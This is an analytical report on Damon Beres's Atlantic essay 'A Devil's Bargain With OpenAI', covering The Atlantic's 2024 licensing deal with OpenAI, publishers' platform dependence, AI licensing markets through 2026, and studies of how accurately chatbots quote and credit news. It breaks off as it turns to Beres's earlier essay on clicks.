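# Damon Beres's essay "A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI" and The Atlantic's content deal

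## The Atlantic's deal with OpenAI and the essay it prompted

Damon Beres, an editor at The Atlantic, published the short essay *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI* in the magazine on 29 May 2024. Earlier that day, The Atlantic had announced a partnership with OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Beres asked whether publishers that sign such deals are repeating the mistakes they made with Google and Facebook, and he ended by doubting that the technology offers them a way forward.

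The Atlantic has been published since 1857 and is owned by Laurene Powell Jobs. By spring 2024 it had passed a million subscriptions and become profitable. Its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, was previously editor-in-chief of the technology magazine Wired. He was still running The Atlantic in September 2026, when he looked back on the OpenAI deal in Peter Kafka's podcast episode *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*. Beres joined in August 2022 as a senior editor for technology coverage, after working at Mashable, The Huffington Post and OneZero, a technology publication he co-founded at Medium (Roush, *The Atlantic hires Beres as senior editor for tech coverage*, 2022).

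The two men work on opposite sides of an editorial firewall, the separation that keeps a publication's business side from influencing its journalism. Thompson negotiates contracts and has no say over stories. Beres wrote that the editorial team does not report to Thompson and that corporate partnerships did not influence the essay.

### Training licences and display rights

An AI company can want two different things from a publisher, and much of the confusion about these deals comes from treating them as the same.

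ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A developer trains the model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions improve. A training licence allows the developer to include a publisher's articles in that writing. Once training ends, the model works without the articles. Their contribution is spread through the weights, and nobody has a practical way to remove one magazine's share.

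A display right is permission for a chatbot to quote or summarise a publisher's articles when it answers someone's question. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant documents and then writes its answer from them. A search product that writes answers this way, instead of only listing links, is called an answer engine. Fetching sources should reduce hallucinations, which are false statements, including invented quotations, that a language model presents as fact. It also lets the product link to its sources.

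Permission to train on its articles brings a publisher a fee but no readers. Permission to display them can bring referral traffic (visits through links on another service), or it can take readers away if the summary is good enough that nobody clicks. The publisher can end display when the contract runs out, but this doesn't affect models already trained on its articles.

### What the two companies agreed

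In its announcement, The Atlantic (2024) described itself as a "premium news source" within OpenAI. ChatGPT would be able to find its articles, and any answer that drew on them would include attribution and a link. The magazine's product team would get privileged access to OpenAI's technology and help shape how future products present news. The Atlantic also said that its editorial team would have no part in the experimental website the product team was building, and that it was not using AI to create its journalism. The same text on OpenAI's site, *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), omits both statements.

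Neither version mentions training. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* reported that OpenAI could license the archive to train its models and use current articles to answer questions. The Verge's *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign content deals with OpenAI* also listed both uses.

Thompson gave a much fuller account six weeks later in an interview with Nilay Patel for the Decoder podcast, which The Verge published on 11 July 2024 as *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*. He said the deal had three or four parts, depending on how one counted.

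The first is the training licence, which lets OpenAI use Atlantic articles in any model it builds in the two years after signing. The magazine has "some controls" over what the models may output. Patel objected that OpenAI could let the deal lapse, stop paying, and keep a model already trained on the archive. Thompson answered that OpenAI was "destroying our data" and that each new model trains on entirely new data, so the company would need another deal by the time it got to GPT-6. He valued the clause partly because it gives The Atlantic leverage in the next negotiation.

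This answers perhaps half of the objection. If the clause works as Thompson described it, a later model can't learn from the articles directly without a new agreement. But the clause doesn't remove the articles' influence from models OpenAI built during the two years, and those models can keep earning money. Later models may also learn from the articles indirectly. Thompson said some model makers had told him they would soon not need publishers at all, because they could train on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. He allowed that such text may itself derive from human originals. Whether the contract covers that case is not public. Two years from the announcement ended in May 2026, and OpenAI now sells models under the GPT-6 name. The name doesn't show whether the clause allows those models to use the articles, because on Thompson's account that depends on when OpenAI built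 them.

The second part is product work. OpenAI gives The Atlantic credits to spend on OpenAI's technology and might add engineering help, though Thompson was vague about that. The credits support Atlantic Labs, the experimental site. Its first tool was a browser extension that shows related Atlantic stories to people reading other websites. One engineer was also building an AI search of the magazine's archive. Thompson described one common method for this, in which a model expands the reader's query into a text of about 500 words and that text is then compared with the database.

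The third part of the deal covers search. In July 2024 OpenAI had announced plans for a search product but had not launched one, and The Atlantic agreed in advance to be included. Thompson reasoned that if people start to navigate the internet this way, the magazine is better off being in the product than being left out. OpenAI did not guarantee any traffic. Search may have been the part of the deal that OpenAI wanted most. Charlie Warzel, who writes for The Atlantic, spoke to executives at several companies that had negotiated with OpenAI and got the sense that it was "far more interested in real-time access to news sites" than in training data (excerpted in Nieman Lab, 2024). The market has since moved in that direction. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 AI licensing deals,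 saw training fading from them.

The last part is a channel for complaints. The magazine's staff could report anything odd they noticed in how ChatGPT linked to news sites, and Thompson said "those things get fixed". Anna Bross, The Atlantic's senior vice president of communications, described the channel to Beres as a "direct line and escalation process" for hallucinations and inaccuracies.

Beres also asked Bross whether the deal might undercut subscriptions by giving ChatGPT users information from behind the paywall. Her answer is the clearest public statement of what ChatGPT may show. "This is not a syndication license," she replied, referring to a licence that would let another outlet republish whole articles. Bross said OpenAI may not reproduce Atlantic articles, or create close copies of whole articles or lengthy excerpts, and its "display of our content cannot exceed their fair-use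 rights". Fair use is the US copyright doctrine that allows some uses of protected work without permission.

Taken at face value, this means that OpenAI got no right to show more of an article than the law already let it show for free. On the display side, it would then have gained access to current articles and the cooperation of a publisher that might otherwise have sued. Thompson told Patel that The Atlantic had considered suing OpenAI and decided against it. The limit is also imprecise, because US courts decide fair use case by case, and nobody can say in advance exactly how long a summary may be. The statement doesn't quite settle Beres's question about the paywall. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so a chatbot could stay well within fair use and still tell a reader the facts reported in a subscriber-only story.

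The price remains secret. Thompson cited a nondisclosure agreement and called the sum "a fair exchange in value". He said it was material to the magazine's revenue in 2024 and 2025, and that nobody should extrapolate it to 2026. He also said a deal like this has about 20 important terms, only a handful of them public. OpenAI did not respond to Beres's questions, and The Atlantic Union complained that both companies had refused to explain the terms to staff.

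Larger publishers had signed with OpenAI before The Atlantic did. Axel Springer, which owns Politico and Business Insider, already had a similar arrangement. News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, had signed a week earlier, in a deal that the Journal valued at over $250 million, according to a headline in Patel's episode notes. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) is also vague about training, granting permission to display articles and "to enhance its products". The New York Times instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, claiming billions of dollars in damages, while OpenAI maintains that training on scraped articles is fair use. Licensing deals can help such a lawsuit, because courts deciding fair use consider harm to the market for the original work, among other factors, and harm is easier to show when a market exists.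 Thompson therefore argued that his deal made a Times victory more likely, an argument that Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, singled out for its legal logic. Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, had gone further, telling Ars Technica that the deals confirm OpenAI knows its unlicensed use is "far from 'fair'". A publisher can also do both, as the Brazilian newspaper Folha did when it settled its suit against OpenAI with a commercial deal, which Tobitt reported in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026).

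### What Beres wrote

The essay is about 1,300 words long, and its tone is more rueful than angry. Beres opens with the news that Thompson has emailed staff about the partnership and that ChatGPT will soon quote Atlantic stories briefly, with a citation and a link. He then introduces the title's image, almost with embarrassment, saying it all feels "a bit like" a deal with the devil, whom he describes by horns and tail but doesn't name.

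Beres objects that AI companies trained their models on other people's work without permission, and that the technology helps people spread convincing fakes and sexual-abuse material. He adds that it has grown while several thousand journalists lost their jobs, though he doesn't say that one caused the other. He considers OpenAI "an unlikely hero swooping in with bags of money" because it has behaved erratically. For stronger criticism, he cites the newspapers that have sued and Jessica Lessin, chief executive of The Information, who had written in The Atlantic that publishers should have "the integrity to say no".

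The middle of the essay recounts how digital publishers have had to fight for readers, and have found it easiest to reach them by building a strategy around whichever technology platform was largest. The result is usually called platform dependence, meaning that a publisher relies on a technology company for readers or money that the company can withdraw. Beres thinks this dependence degraded the work, producing clickbait for social media and formulaic articles for Google's rankings. His main example is BuzzFeed, which took Facebook's money to make live video until Facebook lost interest. Thompson replies in the essay that the publishers that got hurt had bet their businesses on Facebook, whereas The Atlantic will publish the same stories as before and, he hopes, find more readers for them.

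Beres then weighs the deal's promise against its risks. Publishers get some money, may help improve the models, and can build their own tools, which visitors to Atlantic Labs will have to opt in to using. But he cites absurd answers that Google's new AI search feature had just given, and the tendency of all such programs to hallucinate. He imagines a chatbot attributing made-up ideas to real journalists, and wonders whether readers would bother to check. His larger worry is that generative AI "may destroy the internet as we know it", and he asks, without answering, what it would mean for a journalism company to be complicit. He then turns to Bross's assurances about the complaints channel and the limits on display.

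Beres concedes in the last paragraph that he is "no soothsayer" and that generative AI could turn out fine, or even helpful. He writes that retrieval-augmented generation might relieve the most immediate worries about accuracy, and that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had already become "pretty good" at summarising and citing sources. But he cites the Financial Times's description of the underlying models, which still predict likely sequences of words rather than look up facts. He sees clear reasons not to trust their output, and concludes that "for this reason alone" the path the technology seems to offer "may well be a dead end".

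So Beres explicitly bases his conclusion on accuracy, not on the history of Facebook and Google that takes up much of the essay. A reader could reject the comparison with Facebook entirely and still accept the conclusion, or could think that chatbots will become reliable and still fear the dependence. Beres does not say what The Atlantic should do, and only Lessin calls for refusing such deals.

The essay's largest omission is the training licence. Beres describes quotation, citation and links at some length, and complains that AI companies trained on journalism without permission, but he never tells readers that The Atlantic had just given OpenAI permission. He comes closest when he writes that publishers may "perhaps even contribute to AI models that are higher-quality or more accurate". The magazine's press release also left out the licence, and Thompson did not discuss the two-year limit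 or the data clause with Patel until July, so Beres may not have known the details. A subscriber who read only the essay would still have thought the deal was about search results.

He also doesn't say how many of the magazine's readers arrive through Google, how many ChatGPT was sending, or how many The Atlantic expected to gain. Thompson's defence in the essay was that more people would read the stories, but a reader could not judge how likely that was without those numbers.

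## Whether publishers are repeating their dependence on technology platforms

The OpenAI deal gave Beres an "inescapable sense of déjà vu", but he doesn't set out the argument behind the feeling step by step. A reader can assemble it from the middle of his essay in The Atlantic:

1. Publishers that depended on platforms for readers made their work worse.
2. The platforms ended their partnerships with publishers when they lost interest.
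3. OpenAI has behaved erratically, so publishers have little reason to trust it more than they trusted Facebook.
4. A publisher that ties itself to OpenAI therefore risks the same harm.

Beres leaves the reader to draw the final conclusion. It is hard to dispute that publishers chased readers through Facebook and Google, and Thompson doesn't. Beres's claim about OpenAI's character adds less to the argument than it seems to. He names no incident to support it, and the argument works without one, because Facebook didn't have to be erratic to drop its news partners. Even a steady company would drop them if it decided they no longer served its interests.

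The argument also treats two kinds of harm as one. Platforms can make journalism worse, as when editors write headlines for clicks, and they can withdraw money or readers that a publisher has come to need. A publisher can suffer either harm without the other. Google led websites to publish large numbers of search-optimised articles without needing a contract with any of them. A publisher could also take a platform's money for years without changing its journalism, and still have to lay people off when the money stopped.

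### BuzzFeed and Facebook Live

In 2016 BuzzFeed used Facebook's livestreaming service to show staff members wrapping rubber bands around a watermelon until it exploded. Facebook was paying BuzzFeed and other publishers to use the service, but later ended these partnerships. BuzzFeed was valued at $1.7 billion that year. By May 2024, Beres writes, it was worth roughly $100 million, while Facebook's parent company, Meta, was worth about $1.2 trillion.

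The numbers show how unequal the partners were. Facebook could end the experiment and keep growing, and BuzzFeed couldn't make it continue. The numbers don't show that the end of the payments caused BuzzFeed's decline, and Beres doesn't quite claim that, though he puts the facts next to each other. Eight years separate the two valuations, and the advertising market or BuzzFeed's own decisions may have mattered more than live video. Comparing other publishers that took Facebook's money with similar ones that didn't would help show what the payments did, but Beres doesn't make that comparison. Dependence may also explain the $1.7 billion valuation better than the fall, if investors paid so much because they expected Facebook to keep delivering an audience.

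Another difference is that BuzzFeed made videos for Facebook's new service, so when the payments ended, it lost much of its reason to make them. The Atlantic licensed articles that it had already published or was going to publish anyway. If OpenAI leaves, the magazine can still sell them to readers or to another AI company.

Atlantic Labs, which the magazine builds with OpenAI's credits, is the closest parallel to publishers' earlier dependence on platforms. Thompson told Patel in The Verge's interview that his engineers were "just using OpenAI" and so didn't have to rely on Llama, Meta's model. When the credits run out, the magazine will have to pay for the tools, rebuild them on another model or close them. That would be a small problem for a magazine whose revenue comes mainly from subscriptions.

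### Lessin's case for refusing

Jessica Lessin's *Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI* (2024), which The Atlantic had published days earlier, goes much further than Beres's essay. Lessin writes that chasing technology companies' money and distribution "never, ever works as planned". She begins with The Daily, a newspaper for the iPad that Rupert Murdoch launched in 2011. It closed the next year after reportedly spending $40 million. Publishers later made video shows for Facebook and reformatted their articles for its new app, until Facebook cancelled both. The Wall Street Journal had recently laid off staff from a programme to get journalists posting on YouTube, because Google had stopped funding it.

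Lessin thinks the AI deals are "far worse" than the earlier ones. Ten years earlier, publishers could plausibly believe that technology companies would get serious about distributing news, since they were building products such as Google News. An AI company wants to give people a single answer so that they don't have to browse articles at all, and Lessin doubts that anyone will click on a tiny footnote crediting the publisher. On this view, publishers are helping to build their own replacement. They are also selling cheaply, because OpenAI had been offering many of them only $1 million to $5 million a year. A share of the AI company's revenue would be no safer, because no publisher could check how much of the training data was its own.

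Lessin's history lists only failures, so it can't show that such deals never work. Her point that AI products could replace journalism is stronger, and evidence from the New York Times lawsuit has since supported it. Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*, reported that employees of OpenAI and Microsoft had privately given the same warning about their own products.

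Refusing a deal would not necessarily prevent a repeat of that dependence. OpenAI had already trained on journalism without permission, and a chatbot that can't use The Atlantic can answer most questions from other publications. Refusal would threaten AI companies only if many publishers refused together, or if a court made the companies pay. Lessin admired the newspapers that had sued but worried that their cases would end in deals too.

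Publishers would find it difficult to refuse deals collectively. Thompson told Patel that antitrust law stops him from negotiating jointly with Jim Bankoff, the chief executive of Vox Media. He added that the Times has little incentive to join a consortium that pays by the word, because it presumably thinks its words are worth more than other people's. So each publisher decides alone, and holding out while competitors sign is "hardly good business", as Euronews (2024) put it. The same article quoted a more hopeful view, that the lesson of the past decade "isn't to avoid the tech platforms" but to make the right deals with them. That may be right, but it is hard to apply in advance, since the Facebook deals presumably looked right to the people who signed them.

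### Thompson's answer

Thompson accepts much of this history but draws a different lesson from it. He described publishing to Patel as a river, where editors choose and write the stories upstream, and everything the magazine does to get people to read them happens downstream. In his view, publishers were wrong to assume that money from Facebook and Google would continue, but their "much more serious mistake" was to move the platforms upstream and assign stories, edit them, "or change even a word" to make them go viral. He repeated that The Atlantic would not do this for OpenAI.

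Nothing Thompson has disclosed ties OpenAI's payments to what the magazine publishes, so the disclosed terms give little reason to fear editorial harm. But editors wrote clickbait because they could see which headlines brought readers, not because a contract required it, and an editorial firewall doesn't stop an editor from looking at traffic numbers. A similar pressure is forming around chatbots. Pachal (2026), in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for*, mentions working with media companies on generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means shaping pages so that AI systems will use them, much as publishers have shaped pages for Google.

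Thompson offers less on withdrawal, mostly advising publishers to expect it. Technology companies "do deals that end", he told Patel, and they care about their own interests. The headline of an interview a week after the announcement quotes him expressing the same attitude, *If it's good for the company now, work with them* (Scire, 2024). This is sensible budgeting because it keeps a publisher from hiring people it can't afford later, but it doesn't give the publisher a way to keep the money or the readers.

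The Atlantic is protected because subscribers already supplied most of its revenue. After ChatGPT came out, the magazine's staff examined the top hundred Google queries that led people to its site, and a random sample of queries ranked as low as the hundred-thousandth. For each query, they asked whether a perfect chatbot would make it disappear. People who search for the magazine by name would still come, but those who ask about the meaning of life, a query that used to lead to an article by Arthur Brooks, might not. The staff concluded that traffic would fall much more steeply than subscriptions.

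This internal estimate rested on judgement, and Thompson conceded that losing casual readers would also hurt advertising and, to some extent, subscriptions. Still, in September 2026 Kafka described the magazine as profitable and growing, with 1.6 million subscribers. Thompson's answer is therefore fairly convincing for The Atlantic, but much less so for a publisher that gives its articles away and depends on advertising. Beres was asking about publishers in general.

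### A market price and the Times lawsuit

Thompson's claim that his deal would help the Times in court is part of his broader claim that signing helps the whole industry. In the passage that Willison quoted, he said that by "making deals and setting a market" The Atlantic made it easier for itself and others to sell to AI companies. He told Patel that a thousand things more important than the deal would decide the lawsuit. But he was sure that every news organisation would get much more money from AI companies if the Times won, and much less if it lost.

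The two-year term looks clever because The Atlantic got a guaranteed payment while the Times paid the legal costs, and The Atlantic could negotiate again once the law was clearer. Thompson also didn't know whether text would still matter for training by then, which was a reason to sell some of it early.

A secret contract seems unlikely to set a market price, because other publishers can learn from it that OpenAI pays, but not how much. The prices that have leaked vary widely. Lessin reported $1 million to $5 million, while Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and News Corp's deal with OpenAI works out at about $50 million a year. Some of this difference must reflect the publishers' size. The Columbia Journalism Review article also cites Kari McMahon's argument, in the newsletter A Media Operator, that "knee-jerk" deals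 could make industry-wide licensing standards harder to reach. Cheap deals might also hurt the Times, because OpenAI's lawyers could cite them if a court had to calculate damages.

So far the lawsuit has probably helped the deals more than the deals have helped the lawsuit. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, reported that the evidence unsealed in September could strengthen publishers in licensing talks and encourage more of them to sue. That leverage came from the newspaper that sued. However, there may never be a ruling that tests Thompson's claim. Rob Kelly, who tracks AI licensing deals, told The Media Copilot that he expects OpenAI to settle with the Times before it goes public.

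### The deal after May 2026

No report has come to light that the companies renewed the deal, changed it or let it lapse when the two years were up. Thompson's September interview was an obvious chance to address this. Kafka writes that in the episode Thompson explains what the deal "has and hasn't delivered", and why publishers may need to earn money from a web that bots and agents increasingly run. Both remarks are consistent with either a renewed or an expired contract. Finding Atlantic stories in ChatGPT wouldn't settle the question either, because OpenAI maintains that it can make some use of articles without a licence.

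The nearest comparison is Future, the British publisher of PC Gamer and GamesRadar+, which also signed with OpenAI in 2024. The two companies announced a renewal on 3 December 2026 (*OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content*, 2026), so OpenAI has not abandoned all its early partners in the way Facebook did. But Kerr (2026), in *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership*, noted that Future was cutting jobs at the time and had just posted an annual loss of £202.2 million. It would be wrong to blame the loss on OpenAI, but the partnership evidently wasn't enough to prevent the cuts.

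Under the renewal, Future will also give its whole organisation ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, making Future a user of OpenAI's products as well as a supplier. Without knowing the prices, an outsider can't tell how much of the deal's value Future receives as money and how much as software.

OpenAI has also renewed its support for local news. In July 2026 it promised the American Journalism Project another $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years. Tom Rubin, who runs OpenAI's work on intellectual property and content, presented this support and the company's deals with local news companies as part of its mission, not as commercial imperatives, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). He meant to reassure publishers, but they might reasonably be worried instead, because companies that need to save money tend to start by cutting what they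 don't need commercially. At renewal, publishers could ask for a share of ChatGPT's advertising revenue, as Digiday suggested.

### Who needs whom in 2026

Large deals seemed to be slowing by October 2026. Pachal cited a publishing executive who said talks with AI companies had all but stopped, and a media consultant, Katya Gorchinskaya, who considered the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. But well-known publishers were still signing deals. In November OpenAI signed with the media division of the luxury group LVMH, and two days later it announced a deal with Le Figaro. Condé Nast signed with Meta, as Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Kelly thinks mid-sized publishers are worst off, since they lack the lawyers of the big ones and, unlike the small ones, want more than to be discovered.

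Meta, which Beres cites as having paid for Facebook Live videos and then stopped, is now one of the main buyers of journalism for AI. It signed seven multi-year deals in December 2025, and a few months later they were starting to bring some publishers "meaningful" revenue, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing* (2026). News Corp's agreement with Meta is worth up to $50 million a year for three years. People Inc., which owns People and InStyle, named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors to its $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

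Kelly calls licensing income "gravy", because selling an existing article again costs almost nothing. When a licensing deal ends, profit therefore falls by almost the full amount, whereas a publisher that stops making videos for Facebook at least saves the cost of making them. If any publishers are repeating their dependence on Facebook, they are the ones that have begun to present licensing income to shareholders as growth.

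What the AI companies pay for has changed as well. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas Kelly now counts it as the emphasis in 40 to 50 percent of them. More of the money goes to the use of articles in answers. OpenAI describes the Figaro deal in terms of summaries, excerpts and links. (As with The Atlantic's announcement, such a description may leave out part of what the contract allows.)

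Payment is also becoming tied to use. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, used to help publishers charge AI companies for each page their bots collected. In July 2026 it switched to a system in which publishers earn money only when their material contributes to an answer. Google and Microsoft are testing similar systems.

For publishers, a lot depends on what counts as a contribution. Pachal cites a study of more than 548,000 pages by the company AirOps, which found that only about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieves makes it into its final answers. An Ahrefs study of 1.4 million prompts found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit to understand a topic but seldom credits it. A meter that counts only citations would miss that kind of use, and the AI company holds the records. SPUR, a coalition with more than 80 publisher members, has introduced a standard for reporting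 use to them, according to Entangled Text's *News publishers expand AI coalition as legal fights* (2026). The standard will help only if AI companies adopt it.

Thompson also has an interest outside the magazine. His website lists him as a board member of ProRata.AI, a company that promises publishers a share of the revenue from AI answers. As far as Kelly knew in September, ProRata's publishers had not yet received any money.

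Publishers also have to compete with data brokers, which crawl websites and sell the text cheaply to AI developers. One of them, Exa, charges $1 for every 1,000 pages. The Financial Times found a single trial account trying to open about a million of its articles in eight hours. At Exa's rate, a million pages would cost $1,000. People Inc. now blocks all but 38 of the tens of thousands of bots that try to collect its articles each day. Publishers have to block bots before they can bargain, because AI developers won't pay much for articles they can take without permission.

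Thompson said in 2024 that Google had far more leverage over The Atlantic than OpenAI did, because a publisher can't fully block Google. *Trump Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (2026), a video episode from The Information, which Lessin runs, included a segment on Google "playing hardball" with news publishers over licensing.

Suing is the main leverage publishers have left, and more of them are doing it while also signing deals. CNN and USA Today have agreements with Meta, and Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) lists CNN and USA Today's owner among those suing AI companies. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the Times, wants more of this. Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger* reports that he called the profession "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" at a congress of news publishers in June.

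On this evidence, the AI companies hold most of the bargaining power, and Google holds more than OpenAI. The Atlantic is better placed than most publishers because it can walk away, although OpenAI could probably do without The Atlantic too. Payment per answer may weaken even a strong magazine's position. Unlike a fixed fee, it gives editors a reason to write for ChatGPT, which would repeat the mistake that Thompson considered the worst of the Facebook years.

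## Whether chatbots can be trusted to quote journalism and send it readers

When it announced the deal, The Atlantic said that ChatGPT would credit its articles and link to them. A wrong credit is of little use, as is a link that nobody clicks. Beres bases the essay's conclusion on accuracy and says much less about clicks, though he had written an article about them the previous December.

### Beres's doubts about accuracy

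In the days before the essay appeared, Google had been promoting AI Overviews, which show answers written by a language model above the usual list of links. For certain prompts, these answers included suggestions to eat rocks or put glue in pizza sauce. Beres conceded that ChatGPT might do better, but he called relying on it "still a gamble" because language models hallucinate, outsiders can't see how they arrive at an answer, and their training data mixes good writing with "utter junk".

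Beres feared that chatbots might attribute made-up ideas to journalists. A magazine can lose readers' trust over such errors even when the chatbot is entirely to blame. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) cites a survey in which 42 percent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

The complaints channel Bross described should work for recurring faults, such as the odd links Thompson mentioned, because an engineer can fix each one once for everybody. A misquotation is harder to deal with because somebody at the magazine has to find it first, and the magazine can't read other people's conversations with ChatGPT. The misquotation may also disappear and come back, since ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time.

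### How retrieval works and where it fails

Beres conceded that retrieval-augmented generation might help. Products differ in the details, but the process is roughly this:

1. The system decides whether a question needs a web search. If not, the model answers from its training alone.
2. If it does search, it turns the question into one or more queries and sends them to an index of web pages.
3. It selects some of the results and puts passages from them into the model's input, next to the question.
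4. The model writes an answer, still predicting one word after another, but now with those passages to draw on.
5. The system attaches links to the claims that the passages are supposed to support.

Misattribution can happen at any of these steps. A chatbot may skip the search even when someone asks about current events, which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, calls "a product defect" if the company advertises live search. The search may also find a copy instead of the original. For *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), Tow Center researchers asked ChatGPT about a New York Times story on an endangered whale. The Times blocks OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, and ChatGPT cited a site that had plagiarised the entire article. In other cases, the page may be old. The EBU and BBC found that Microsoft's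 Copilot had reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, citing a BBC article from 2006.

A model can also have the right page and still get the wording or the speaker of a quotation wrong. Perplexity, an answer engine, quoted a union leader as complaining about "drastic pay reductions" when the leader had said "savage pay cuts". ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to President Zelensky, although the page it cited named the right person.

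A licence gives OpenAI dependable access to the original article, which can help with the search, but it doesn't by itself make quotations accurate, because the model composes the wording anew each time. Ordinary software could compare every quotation with the fetched page before anyone sees the answer, so it is a little surprising that errors like Perplexity's got through.

### Tests on news

The Tow Center ran its study six months after The Atlantic signed with OpenAI. Researchers took quotations from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked ChatGPT to identify the sources. They used only quotations for which Google or Bing returned the source article in the top three results. ChatGPT got at least part of the answer wrong in 153 of 200 cases and indicated difficulty in seven. It attributed a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel to Time magazine, an error close to what Beres had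 imagined.

OpenAI objected that this was "an atypical test of our product". The objection is fair, since few people paste in a quotation to find its source, and 40 of the 200 quotations came from publishers that blocked the search crawler. But even if ChatGPT failed on all 40, it was wrong on at least 113 of the other 160. The task, though unusual, also tests the attribution promised in the deal.

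In February 2025 the centre gave a similar task to eight search tools and published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Together the tools answered more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times. Many links were also useless, including 154 Grok 3 citations that led to error pages.

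Chatbots did better on ordinary questions, though still not well. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised the largest test of this kind. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists judged 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 percent of them. Poor sourcing was the most common fault, affecting 31 percent of answers, and 20 percent had serious accuracy problems. Google's Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 36 percent for ChatGPT. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12 percent had a significant error in the quotation.

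These journalists may have been stricter than most readers, because the questions asked the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and its staff then marked the answers. Among the answers the BBC marked, the share with significant problems had fallen to 37 percent, from 51 percent in a round it had run six months earlier. ChatGPT's accuracy hadn't improved, which may be unsurprising because both rounds tested it with the same model, GPT-4o.

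The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The study closest to a repeat is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), by Suzgun, Shen and colleagues. Over 14 days in February 2026, they asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories, in six languages. Four of the chatbots got more than 90 percent right. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 85 percent, and its older GPT-4o mini scored 69 percent.

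More than 70 percent of the errors came from retrieval, meaning the chatbot fetched the wrong page or nothing useful. When it had the right page, it almost always found the right answer. When a question contained a small false premise, as it might if someone half-remembered a story, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent, depending on the model.

These scores probably overstate somewhat how well the chatbots perform. BBC stories are easy to find on the web, and when Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options in a smaller test, the best systems' scores fell by 11 to 13 percent. Still, the results are much better than any Beres could have cited in May 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models.

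Other tests from 2026 are also fairly encouraging. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes. For the first report, its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions. Many were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current and were inconsistent about crediting sources. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) covers a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Chatbots mostly debunked Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda and did better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results, which produced the rocks and glue examples Beres cited, did worse.

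Chatbots have therefore become much better at getting the news right. It is less clear whether they have improved as much at identifying who reported it, because nobody seems to have repeated the Tow Center's attribution test on the newer models.

### Whether a licence helped

Publishers with licences did not clearly fare better. In November 2024 the Tow Center found that ChatGPT frequently cited or represented The Atlantic's work inaccurately, even though the magazine had a deal and allowed all of OpenAI's crawlers. The same was true of News Corp's New York Post. Three months later Time, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that chatbots identified most accurately. But ChatGPT recognised only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner, Hearst, also had a deal, and it supplied no link for that one. With only ten articles per publisher,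 chance could explain much of the difference.

Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told the Tow Center that the AI companies intended to present partners' work accurately but had not committed to being right every time. He expected the product to keep improving: "Today is the worst that the product will ever be."

A licence may have more effect on how often a publisher appears. Adam Fry of OpenAI said that partners would not automatically get higher priority in ChatGPT's search. Yet when a writer for Poynter (2024) used it to look for news from Florida cities just after its launch, most of the links went to outlets with OpenAI deals, and none of the first results came from the state's largest newspapers. These were one person's searches, and local papers may have been missing for other reasons.

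The EBU and Suzgun tests both used broadcasters' journalism, so they can't show how ChatGPT treats The Atlantic now.

### The earlier worry about clicks

In the essay, Beres raises the possibility that publishers will be complicit in destroying the internet, but he doesn't explain how that would happen. He had explained it in *ChatGPT Is Turning the Internet Into Plumbing* (2023), which he wrote for The Atlantic on the day OpenAI announced its deal with Axel Springer.

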